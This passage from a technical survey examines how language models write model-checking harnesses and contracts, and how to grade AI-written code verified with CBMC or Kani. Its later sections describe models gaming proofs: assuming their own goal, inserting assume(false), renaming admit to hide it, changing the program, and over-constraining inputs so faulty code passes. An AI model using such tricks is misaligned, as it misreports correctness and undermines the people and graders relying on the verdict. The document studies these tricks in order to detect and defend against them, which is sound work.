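In Rust, "unsafe" marks a function whose caller must meet conditions that the compiler doesn't check, such as passing a valid pointer. These functions are the most likely to have real preconditions, so one would expect a low pass rate from harnesses that assume nothing. Harnesses also fail for other reasons. Cook and colleagues attribute the 4,778 unsuccessful harnesses to missing models, timeouts and unsupported features. They label a failure "needs contract" if it occurs on values that a well-behaved caller would never create. A real bug could get the same label until someone writes the contract.

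The 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract are harder to interpret. Cook and colleagues call such a pass a strong guarantee, because the function cannot cause any of the errors Kani checks for, however a program calls it. But the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) calls some of these passes "a useful triage signal, not yet a complete safety proof".

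An unsafe function may do no damage until after it returns. For example, Rust has a function that turns bytes into a C string without checking that they end in a zero. It can return normally when the zero is missing, but code that later searches for the end of the string may read past the end of the bytes. A harness that only calls the function can't detect this, even if it excludes no inputs, because it has no assertion about the result. Only 989 functions in the campaign, 694 of them with hand-written harnesses, have passed against a contract, which can include such an assertion.

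The campaign has found an incorrect result from a vector shift operation, missing `unsafe` markings, and mistakes in comments and documentation, but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. According to the Rust Foundation, Autoharness still skips more than 9,600 generic functions, or about 28% of the library.

### HarnessLLM: inputs derived from tests

A project's tests already show how to build complicated inputs and in what order to call its functions. *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a system that converts these tests into Kani harnesses. A language model first splits each test into calling scenarios and removes the assertions, because the system looks only for memory errors and panics. It then replaces the constants with parameters. A test that calls `lookup(3)` would become a function that calls `lookup(i)`, and the harness would pass it an arbitrary `i`.

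When Kani cannot generate values of a type directly, HarnessLLM looks for a public constructor, a function that outside code can call to create a value of that type. It passes the constructor arbitrary arguments and repeats the process for any argument that also has a complicated type. This should avoid many of Autoharness's false alarms, because a constructor normally enforces the library's rules. For example, a constructor for durations would keep the nanoseconds below one billion.

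Wang and colleagues ran HarnessLLM with GPT-4.1 on nine Rust libraries with 494 tests. It extracted 294 scenarios and produced a compiling harness for each, taking an average of 145 seconds and three cents per harness. Autoharness succeeded on an average of 41% of the same scenarios. It did worst on pdf-rs, a library for reading PDF files, where it failed on more than 92%.

Both figures measure how many harnesses were generated, not how many inputs they cover. The comparison is also dated, because it used Kani 0.63.0, the last version before Autoharness supported structs and enums. Autoharness could probably now handle some of the types it failed on, but private fields and growable lists would still be a problem.

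HarnessLLM's harnesses exposed six bugs, all in pdf-rs, whose developers have fixed five. One was in a function that reads text two bytes at a time. If the number of bytes is odd, the last group has only one byte, but the function still reads a second. The existing test used an even number of bytes, so it never caused the error.

### What HarnessLLM's inputs leave out

The harness that found this bug is also over-constrained. Its list of bytes gets an arbitrary length, but the language model added a limit:

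```rust
const SLICE_MAX_LEN: usize = 10;
let l = kani::any_where(|x| *x < SLICE_MAX_LEN);
```

The longest list therefore has nine bytes. According to a comment in the original test, the list there has ten, so the harness cannot reproduce the test it came from. A one-byte list is enough to trigger this bug, but the harness would have missed a bug that needed ten bytes.

Wang and colleagues also ran this harness with a loop bound of 10 and unwinding assertions turned off. These settings are reasonable for finding bugs, since any failure still comes with a counterexample, but a pass would mean little.

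Constructors can exclude inputs in a less visible way. The running example in *HarnessLLM* has a type that contains a list of numbers, with this constructor:

```rust
pub fn new(e: u32, sz: usize) -> Self {
    Object { obj: vec![e; sz] }
}
```

The expression `vec![e; sz]` creates a list of `sz` copies of `e`, so the harness can produce [7, 7, 7] but never [7, 8]. Among lists of two 32-bit numbers, it covers one in 4.3 billion. If another function in the library can change a single element, real programs can create lists that the harness never examines. A reviewer may miss this gap because the harness has no assume statement and leaves both constructor arguments unrestricted.

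These two examples show why unconstrained arguments don't guarantee statement coverage, although Wang and colleagues argue that theirs do. This constructor can never reach a branch that runs only for lists with two different elements. A cover statement for a list with two different elements would reveal the gap.

The original tests limit the harnesses too. HarnessLLM generalizes the values in a test but keeps its sequence of calls, so the harness misses any bug that appears only after an untested sequence. The system checks that each new scenario enters the same functions as the original test when given the same constants. In the published breakdown, 272 of 293 scenarios (about 93%) did. Wang and colleagues write that they exclude the others, yet they report harnesses for all 294 scenarios, so about 20 harnesses may follow a different sequence from their tests.

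### Comparing a function model with the real function

A harness can also lose inputs through its function models. The October 2026 prototype by Shanmuganathan and colleagues has two automatic checks for these models. Its soundness guard rejects a model that leaves out something the real function can do. Its precision guard detects failures that occur only because a model allows behavior the real function cannot produce.

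The counter example from the first section shows why both are necessary. In this build, `add` allows a maximum growth of 10. The real `toAdd` returns −10 for the argument −32,768 and a number from 0 to 10 for every other argument.

The agent tried four models of `toAdd`. The last row of this table adds a fifth, which it did not propose:

| Return values the model allows | Includes all real behaviour? | Result for `add` |
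|---|---|---|
| Any 16-bit number | yes | false alarm: argument 0, return value −67 |
| −10 to 10 | yes | false alarm: argument 0, return value −4 |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | yes | false alarm: argument 0, return value −10 |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the argument is −32,768 | yes | real failure: argument −32,768, return value −10 |
| 0 to 10 | no | passes |

The precision guard produced the first three corrections. It runs the real program with the values from CBMC's counterexample and checks whether the same failure occurs. The real `toAdd` returns 0 for an argument of 0, so the first three failures did not recur. The fourth failure recurred, and the agent reported it as a bug.

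The fifth model hides the bug by leaving out the −10. The soundness guard would catch this by turning the model's assumption into an assertion about the real function:

```c
short val = nondet_short();
short r = toAdd(val);             /* the real function */
assert(0 <= r && r <= 10);        /* what the model assumes */
```

CBMC would find the argument −32,768, and the guard would return it to the agent with a request for a weaker model. In this run the agent never proposed a model that was too narrow, but Shanmuganathan and colleagues saw other language models do so in their initial experiments.

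In their tests on the three old bugs from curl and libuv, the agent received only the name of the function to check:

| Project | Bug | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | DNS reply with extra bytes at the end violates an assertion | failure found | unknown |
| curl | HTTP header with an empty name violates an assertion | failure found | unknown |
| libuv | assertion rejects the highest valid Unicode character | failure found | safe |

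For the repaired code, CBMC reached a verdict only on libuv, where the assertion had been wrong rather than the code. "Unknown" is the accurate result for the other two, but it would give a grader no basis for passing either repair.

The soundness guard covers only function models. Under its instructions, the agent may also add assume statements for whatever real callers guarantee, and must keep inputs small so that loops fit within the bound. The guard does not check either kind of restriction against the callers. `lookup` calls no other function, so the guard would have nothing to check, and the agent could assume `i < 16` directly in the harness.

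Both guards also depend on the developers' assertions staying unchanged, so blocking the agent's attempts to edit those assertions was as important as the guards.

### BMC-Agent: preconditions inferred from callers

BMC-Agent does check restrictions on inputs. It first writes a contract for every function from the function's code and some of its callers. Sun and colleagues explain that a contract based on the code alone can mistake a bug for intended behaviour. For example, the body of `lookup` suggests that the index should be below 16, but a caller that passes a byte from a network packet contradicts this. When a function's code and its callers conflict, the agent can retrieve more callers and revise the contract.

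After CBMC reports a failure, BMC-Agent tests it in four steps. First, it replaces the function models with the real functions and checks whether the failure remains. It then works up through the callers to check whether they can supply the failing input. Next, an agent writes a program that starts from the highest caller, and BMC-Agent runs it to see whether it fails. Finally, BMC-Agent uses a language model to assess whether the failure could occur in the deployed system. If BMC-Agent rejects the failure at any step, the agent proposes a narrower contract.

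Sun and colleagues set out four conditions that such a change should meet:

- It removes the failure in question.
- It leaves at least one possible input.
- It removes no other failure, unless BMC-Agent has already judged that failure impossible too.
- No known caller can violate it. For a change to a function model, the real function must not be able to violate it either.

They point out that making a failure disappear doesn't show that the change was right, because a bad restriction also makes failures disappear. The fourth condition is the one that protects against over-constraint, and BMC-Agent checks it with the solver.

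BMC-Agent doesn't enforce the third. For the table function, CBMC might report a failure at index 200, and the agent might propose `i < 16`. That condition also excludes 239 failing indices that CBMC didn't report. If no known caller can pass any of them, excluding them hides no bug within the project.

These four conditions apply only to changes. For the first contract, Sun and colleagues list only a run of the model checker, which assumes the precondition and tests the function. An overly strong precondition makes this test easier to pass, so BMC-Agent could catch the error only later, when it checks the callers. Another agent chooses loop bounds and decides which optional checks to enable, such as arithmetic overflow. A wrong choice could hide a bug, as the missing division-by-zero check did in FreeRTOS.

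The best evidence that BMC-Agent seldom hides bugs comes from 29 Linux driver programs, each with a known reachable error. CBMC alone found 10 of the errors, and BMC-Agent with the same engine found 18. BMC-Agent returned "unknown" for the other 11 programs and never wrongly reported one as safe. However, the programs came from a verification competition with their harnesses already written, so BMC-Agent had to generate less than it would for a new function.

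Sun and colleagues used the system's reports to propose 42 fixes for Linux, and the maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026. They also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, 32 of them in the bootloader u-boot. The system therefore finds bugs in mature code, but we can't tell from these numbers how many its contracts concealed.

### KaPilot: contracts written from documentation

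*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) generates Kani contracts for unsafe Rust functions. It withholds the function's code from the language model that writes the contract, so that the model doesn't copy the code's mistakes. The model works from a list of safety requirements that another agent derives from the documentation. Other agents compare the contract with the list and run Kani. If Kani reports a failure, the model revises the contract.

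After a successful run, KaPilot tests for vacuity by adding a postcondition that is always false and running Kani again. This postcondition has the same purpose as `assert(false)` in a harness.

This caught a mistake in a contract for `as_flattened`, which turns a list of arrays into one long list. The documentation has a special rule for element types that take up no memory: the total number of elements must not overflow. The model wrote the rule like this, in shortened form:

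```rust
requires(is_zero_sized && total_fits)     // first attempt
requires(!is_zero_sized || total_fits)    // corrected
```

The first version requires every element type to be zero-sized. With ordinary elements such as integers, the precondition is false, so Kani discards every execution. The corrected version applies the rule only to zero-sized types.

Kani checks a contract separately for each concrete type, so the result of the vacuity test depends on which types the harness uses. With a zero-sized type, the faulty precondition allows some executions, so the added postcondition fails as it should and the test doesn't reveal the mistake. Only a harness whose elements have nonzero size exposes it.

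KaPilot can run several attempts and combine the weakest precondition it finds, which allows the most inputs, with the strongest postcondition, which checks the most about the result. Kani then has to verify the combination. This makes over-constrained contracts less likely, but it can't remove an unnecessary restriction that appears in every attempt.

The evaluation used 54 functions from the Rust standard library campaign for which experts had already written contracts. With GPT-5, KaPilot produced contracts that passed Kani for 48 of them. Two of the researchers independently compared each one with the expert version:

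| Compared with the expert's contract | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 38 | 18 |
| Weaker | 3 | 13 |
| Stronger | 7 | 16 |
| Different | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the 48 contracts, or about 15%, were over-constrained because their preconditions excluded inputs that the expert allowed, yet they had passed both Kani and the vacuity test. Weak postconditions were twice as common. Altogether, 17 contracts had at least one of these faults, and Kani returned the same verdict for them as for the 31 good ones.

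Plain prompting did much worse. When a single language model wrote the contracts and received only Kani's error messages, 28 contracts passed, but only eight of those were good.

Even a good contract doesn't guarantee a complete check, because the harness supplies the inputs. For the string-length function `strlen`, *KAPILOT* shows a contract that allows strings of almost any length and a harness that creates a 32-byte array. Kani therefore verifies the contract only for strings that fit in that array.

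### Which results measure over-constraint

| System | Main results | Evidence about excluded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoharness | harnesses produced and passed | adds no restrictions of its own, but does not test the contracts it assumes |
| HarnessLLM | harnesses that compile, bugs found | none |
| Prototype by Shanmuganathan and colleagues | three known bugs exposed | compares each function model with the real function, but not the assumptions about inputs |
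| BMC-Agent | bugs found and confirmed | checks later restrictions against known callers; no false pass on 29 faulty drivers |
| KaPilot | contracts that pass and match an expert's | seven of 48 preconditions too strong |

Only KaPilot's evaluation gives a rate of over-constrained results, and measuring it required expert contracts and more than 30 hours of manual comparison. The researchers also ran KaPilot on 70 functions without expert contracts. For those, they could report that 50 contracts passed Kani with GPT-5, but not how many were too strong.

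## Who should write the harness when AI-written code is graded

A grader with thousands of submissions can't compare every set of assumptions with an expert's, as the KaPilot researchers did, so it matters a lot who chooses them. An expert can write a harness for each submission, the grader can supply one shared harness for the task, or the model can write a harness along with its code.

### An expert for each submission

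An expert can read the task and the code, work out which inputs real callers send, and adapt the harness to whatever design the code uses. The expert also has no stake in whether the code passes.

The main obstacle to having experts write the harnesses is time. The engineers who verified AWS C Common finished only two or three harnesses per person per week, and a model can write that many functions in minutes. Their harnesses also contained mistakes that survived review, as do other experts' specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers used a small patch to disable the removal of duplicate requests, and the broken system still verified.

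### One harness for everybody

If the grader finalizes the harness before any code is submitted, nobody can tailor its assumptions to hide a particular bug. The model checker then checks every submission against the same inputs, and one careful review of the harness covers all of them.

Recent benchmarks for Dafny, Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs) and Verus (a verifier for Rust) follow this approach with specifications, which serve as the harness. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications and requires a model to write both the code and the proof for each. A script inserts the model's answer into marked gaps in a file, so the model can't edit the contract around them. The script also rejects known ways of bypassing the verifier, such as `assume(false)` and Lean's placeholder `sorry`. Without this check, a model could pass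 a Verus task by leaving the gap unchanged, because it initially contains `assume(false)`. The researchers also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in another, erasing the contract in between, but none did.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) took 849 proof tasks from verified Rust systems and kept the human-written specifications, which average 498 lines per task. The instructions forbid cheating, and a separate checker makes sure the model has not modified the task. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks, so fixed specifications don't make such tasks too hard for models.

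Under this arrangement, one bad harness makes the grade of every submission it checks unreliable. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so in those cases the models had solved a different task from the one intended.

Silva and colleagues measured weak specifications on a larger scale. They call a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it but return different outputs for the same permitted input. To prove this, their tool changes the original program, checks that the changed version still verifies, and finds an input on which the two differ. In one task from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark with specifications written by a language model, the program must compute how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long. The specification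 requires only that the answer not be negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

VeriEquivBench labelled that specification strong. In its single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Human annotators did better on another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, where Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of 218 labels. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since a task can have more than one right answer.

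A strong specification can still be over-constrained, because the definition of strength considers only inputs that meet the precondition. For example, a contract for the unrepaired `lookup` from the table example could have the precondition `i < 16` and the postcondition that the result is `table[i]`. This contract counts as strong because it allows exactly one output for each permitted index.

### Correct code that a fixed harness rejects

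A fixed harness depends on the function's name, parameters and return type. A harness written for a `lookup` that returns −1 for a bad index won't compile with a submission that returns a status code and writes the table entry through a pointer. The task description therefore has to specify the interface, which rules out some good designs.

A harness can also reject code because it omits a precondition the code relies on. For example, a harness that passes a buffer of any length will reject `read_u32`, a VibeOS helper from Sun and colleagues that leaves the length check to its callers. BMC-Agent first proposed only that the pointer not be null. After CBMC found a buffer that was too short, the agent proposed that four bytes be readable. A grader with a fixed harness would have to anticipate this condition before seeing the helper.

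A harness may omit a precondition even when the task states it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a contest problem which guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n given rectangles share a common point. Two models omitted this guarantee when they translated the problem into a specification. A correct solution relies on the guarantee, so nobody could prove the solution correct against either model's specification.

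It helps to apply the fixed harness only to the outermost function. The task description should specify that function's interface and permitted inputs anyway, and the model can still divide the work among helpers as it likes. The helpers then receive only the inputs that the submitted code passes to them. If that code can pass `read_u32` a short buffer, verification rightly fails.

Harnesses generated from types, like those of Kani Autoharness, avoid some of the manual work but have the same difficulty with preconditions.

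### The model writes both

The model has information about the interface it chose and what each helper expects, and it can easily produce a harness for every new function. If it writes out its assumptions, a reviewer also learns something about the code that would otherwise remain implicit.

No published benchmark appears to grade AI-written code by running CBMC or Kani on harnesses written by the same model. Some do let a model write its own specification. For example, VerifyThisBench requires the model to write the specification, code and proof together, according to Bursuc and colleagues.

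The closest evidence on grading comes from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,403 C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Three models received each problem statement with a program and wrote a contract for the program, without being told whether it was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the contract. Frama-C constructs a general proof instead of searching up to a bound, but its verdict also depends on what the contract assumes and requires.

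A faithful contract should make a wrong program fail. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a contract that was classified as faithful. Most of the others received contracts that Frama-C could not parse, that failed for another reason, or that the researchers could not classify. But some wrong programs passed:

| Contracts written by | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs among all passes |
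|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |

The last column would be lower if the benchmark contained fewer wrong programs. Even so, a pass under GPT-5.4-mini's contracts was weak evidence, since 15% of correct programs passed and so did 9% of wrong ones. False passes were most common among the simplest programs. Of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops, 29 passed under this model's contracts. Frama-C could prove very little about programs with nested loops, so few of them could pass falsely.

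Wang and colleagues divide the false passes into two kinds. A weak contract requires too little to expose the bug, while a misled contract follows the faulty code. Across the three models, 111 of the 185 false passes came from misled contracts.

Many of the misled contracts were probably over-constrained. To classify the contracts, the researchers ran the programs on contest test cases and checked the contract during each run. A passing contract counted as misled if it stopped more than 40% of the runs with wrong answers, or more than 10% of the runs with right answers. Once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its contract, a run should normally violate the contract only if the input breaks the precondition. The contracts that stopped these runs therefore seem to have excluded valid test inputs, although the researchers don't report this separately.

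The study also compares the contracts with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language and then predicts whether it is correct. On balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and wrong programs, HoarePrompt scored between 70% and 91%, depending on the model, and the contracts scored between 20% and 26%. The contracts' scores understate how well they work as a grader, because a wrong program counts as accepted whenever its contract was unfaithful, even if verification failed. If only the verdicts count, the contracts score between 53% and 61%, which is still much worse than HoarePrompt and only slightly better than guessing.

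These models judged other people's code and were not rewarded for passing it, but their false passes show that a model can still fit a contract to faulty code. Their reasoning mode was switched off, so they might do better with it on.

### What changes when the verdict is the score

The checker reports a failure only if A ∧ B ∧ ¬P has a solution. Adding an assumption to A can remove solutions but never create one, so it may turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse.

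An expert can also hide a failure by adding an assumption, but doing so defeats the purpose of the work. Experts do restrict inputs to reduce solver time, which is how the multiplication harness in AWS C Common lost most of its inputs. A model scored only on the verdict isn't penalized for adding assumptions and sometimes gains a point by doing so.

The model doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose it adds `i < 16` to 10% of its harnesses at random, whether or not the function checks the index. A trainer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model on them. The results depend on how often the model writes a correct function:

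| Attempts with a correct function | Attempts that pass | Passing attempts with `i < 16` | Passing attempts with a faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 22% | 13% |
| 4% | 13.6% | 74% | 71% |

On the easier task, the assumption becomes about twice as common among the attempts the model learns from. On the harder task, most of the passing attempts are faulty functions that passed only because of the assumption. So the incentive is strongest on the tasks where the model most needs to improve.

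Researchers have seen something similar in practice. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes how a team trained models to write Verus proofs and found that smaller models in particular were prone to cheating. Without a filter for such proofs, the models tended to cheat more and more as training went on. *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a related trick in Dafny, where a model was supposed to add only annotations but changed `b := a+1` in the program to `b := a`. Each of these tricks has a counterpart in a proof harness:

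| What the model did | Why verification succeeded | Counterpart with CBMC or Kani |
|---|---|---|
| Turned postconditions into preconditions | the proof assumed its own goal | an assume statement that repeats the assertion |
| Added an assume statement inside the function | the verifier accepted the missing fact | the same |
| Put an endless loop before the return | no execution reached the postcondition | a low loop bound with unwinding assertions off |
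| Changed the program | the verifier checked different code | a harness that calls a simplified copy |

The most common trick was to change the specification. The team's filter therefore compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of each function's specification before and after the model works on the code, and looks for added assumptions. Verus now requires every loop to have an argument that it ends.

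Code can be correct even if the model cheated on its proof. In one published example, a function checks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. It correctly returns false as soon as it finds one that isn't, but the model assumed the remaining fact instead of proving it. A grader should reject the proof without concluding that the function is faulty.

Searching for the word `assume` is not enough to catch these tricks. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists a macro that hides `assume(false)` behind another name, and an import that gives the name `shh` to Verus's `admit`, which accepts a goal without proof. Its checks reject any such device that appears in the answer but not in the task.

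There is also evidence that models do not cheat constantly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. The models translated each problem into Lean and proved the result, so they could have chosen convenient axioms. Between 87% and 99% of their answers compiled, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming when one model did both jobs in a single process. This is reassuring about those models on those problems, but it is much weaker evidence about a model later trained on the verdict, because that training favours whatever passes.

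### The model proposes and the grader decides

Mixed arrangements use what a language model infers about the code but don't let it set the criteria for passing. In BMC-Agent, for example, language models propose the contracts, and a conventional program turns them into harnesses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) puts a simpler limit on the model. In its system, EVIDENT, a language model writes C harnesses for the Linux kernel. The model chooses where to enter the kernel and sets up the necessary objects, but any number the harness supplies should range over every value of its type. Only the kernel's own code may narrow that range. Under this rule, a harness for `lookup` could start from a caller that computes the index as `key & 15`, with an arbitrary `key`. Real code would then keep the index below 16, so the harness would need no assume statement.

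The grader has to compare a proposed precondition with something outside the submitted function, such as its callers or the task description, because testing it against the function alone can miss a bug. In *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025), a model proposes a program's weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the program works. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that meet the condition and still make the program fail. For the unrepaired `lookup`, the weakest precondition is `i < 16`, so a correct answer would pass this test while ruling out the inputs that trigger the bug.

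When a new function has no callers yet, a grader could check the harness's assume statements against test cases known to be right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* presents Coins, which evaluates AI-written specifications this way. If the task includes a test with index 200 and an expected result of −1, then an assumption that excludes 200 contradicts the task.

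It seems best for the grader to define the outermost interface, its permitted inputs and the assertions. The model can propose preconditions for its own helpers, and the checker should assert each one wherever the submitted code calls the helper. Model-written harnesses are still useful for finding bugs, because running the code can confirm a counterexample.

### Grading two submissions

Some graders will still receive harnesses from the model under test, and the following procedure is for them. It has the same aim as the validator in *DafnyCert*, which rechecks every result so that nobody has to trust the tool or person that produced it.

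Suppose the task is to add up the data bytes in a network packet of at most eight bytes. The first byte states how many data bytes follow, and the function must return −1 if the packet is too short. Two models submit almost the same code:

```c
int sum_packet(const uint8_t *p, size_t len) {
  if (len == 0 || p[0] >= len) return -1;    /* honest submission only */
  int s = 0;
  for (size_t i = 1; i <= p[0]; i++) s += p[i];
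  return s;
}

void harness(void) {
  size_t len = nondet_size_t();
  __CPROVER_assume(len <= 8);
  uint8_t *p = malloc(len);
  __CPROVER_assume(p != NULL);
  __CPROVER_assume(len > 0 && p[0] < len);   /* over-constrained only */
  int r = sum_packet(p, len);
  if (len > 1 && p[0] == 1) assert(r == p[1]);
}
```

In the honest submission, the function checks the stated length. The over-constrained submission leaves out that check and assumes in the harness that the packet is long enough. CBMC reports success for both.

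**Is the real function called?** The grader compiles the submitted source file, confirms that the harness calls `sum_packet`, and puts `assert(false)` on the function's first line. Both runs now fail, as they should if they reach the function. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) lists a similar call check among the usual tests for AI-written fuzzing harnesses.

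To check whether the assumptions can be met, the grader removes that line and puts `assert(false)` after the last assume statement. Both runs fail again, so neither set of assumptions is contradictory. But the over-constrained harness allows only 36 of the 2,048 combinations of a length from 1 to 8 and a first byte.

The grader checks whether any execution reaches the assertion in the harness and the memory checks that CBMC inserted. In both submissions, executions reach all of them and cover every line of both functions.

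**Does the harness catch mutants?** The grader makes mutants from its own correct solution, which in this case is the same as the honest function, and runs both harnesses on them:

| Change to the correct solution | Honest harness | Over-constrained harness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `len == 0 \|\|` | fails | passes |
| `p[0] >= len` becomes `p[0] > len` | fails | passes |
| `i <= p[0]` becomes `i < p[0]` | fails | fails |

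The first two mutants read outside the packet, but only for packets that the over-constrained harness excludes. The third leaves out the last data byte, so the assertion about packets with one data byte catches it in both harnesses.

**Do callers meet the preconditions?** The grader's program calls the function like this:

```c
uint8_t buf[8];
size_t len = receive(buf);       /* 0 to 8 bytes from the network */
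int total = sum_packet(buf, len);
```

Each assumption in the harness becomes an assertion just before the call. If the model of `receive` is accurate, the pointer is never null and the length is at most 8, so the honest submission's assumptions hold. The over-constrained submission assumes `buf[0] < len`, and that assertion fails on a three-byte packet that begins with 200. When the grader runs that submission on this packet, the code reads far beyond the buffer, which confirms the bug.

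The honest function also relies on a precondition, since it would crash if `p` were null. A fixed harness that allowed null pointers would have failed the function for an input the program never passes to it.

The same five checks would have caught many of the errors in earlier sections:

| Check | Earlier cases it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Real function called | Codex's simplified copies; the FreeRTOS harness that called an outdated version of its target |
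| Assumptions can be met | the x86_64 proof that examined no address |
| Assertions reached | the impossible branch in the `s_swap` harness; the FreeRTOS TCP harness with an invalid packet length |
| Mutants caught | the misplaced comparison in s2n-tls; the FreeRTOS harness without a division-by-zero check |
| Callers meet preconditions | the unlimited path length in RIOT |

The mutant check depends on which mutants the grader makes. It catches the missing division-by-zero check, for example, only if one of the mutants removes the code that prevents a zero divisor. The caller check needs a complete list of callers, which a grader can guarantee only for a closed program. For a public function, the task description has to state what outside callers may do.

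The first three checks add a few short runs, and each mutant adds one more. The grader could feasibly run dozens of mutants if the harness is as quick as most in the survey of open-source projects.

### Scoring a vacuous pass

Some verification tools already label a vacuous pass "inconclusive", which is accurate because the run provides no evidence for or against the code. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to infer contracts for C functions and reports a proof as inconclusive if a precondition can never hold. BMC-Agent does much the same when CBMC checked no conditions.

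The grader should record a vacuous pass as inconclusive and award no points, but still count the task in the average. Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks and submits a contradictory harness for the other four. It scores 100% if vacuous passes count as successes, and also if the grader leaves those four tasks out, since it passed the six that remain. It gets the correct score of 60% only if each vacuous pass counts as zero.

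This applies when the model wrote the assumptions. If the contradiction is in the grader's harness, the model is not to blame, and the grader should repair the harness and rerun every submission.

Giving vacuous passes the same score as ordinary failures removes the reward for passing vacuously. Scoring them lower to discourage cheating would favor over-constraints that are harder to detect, because contradictions are the easiest kind to catch. For example, `i < 16` would become more attractive than `i < 16 && i > 16`, although both hide the same bug. A lower score would also punish honest mistakes like the one in x86_64.

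The grader should score an over-constrained pass by the result of the caller check. If a caller can break the assumption and trigger the bug, as in the packet example, the submission fails. If every caller in a closed program meets the assumption, the submission passes, and the grader should publish the assumption with the result. If there are no callers and the task doesn't say whether the assumption is allowed, the result is inconclusive and earns no credit until somebody approves the assumption. This can delay credit for a correct function, so task descriptions should state the permitted inputs.
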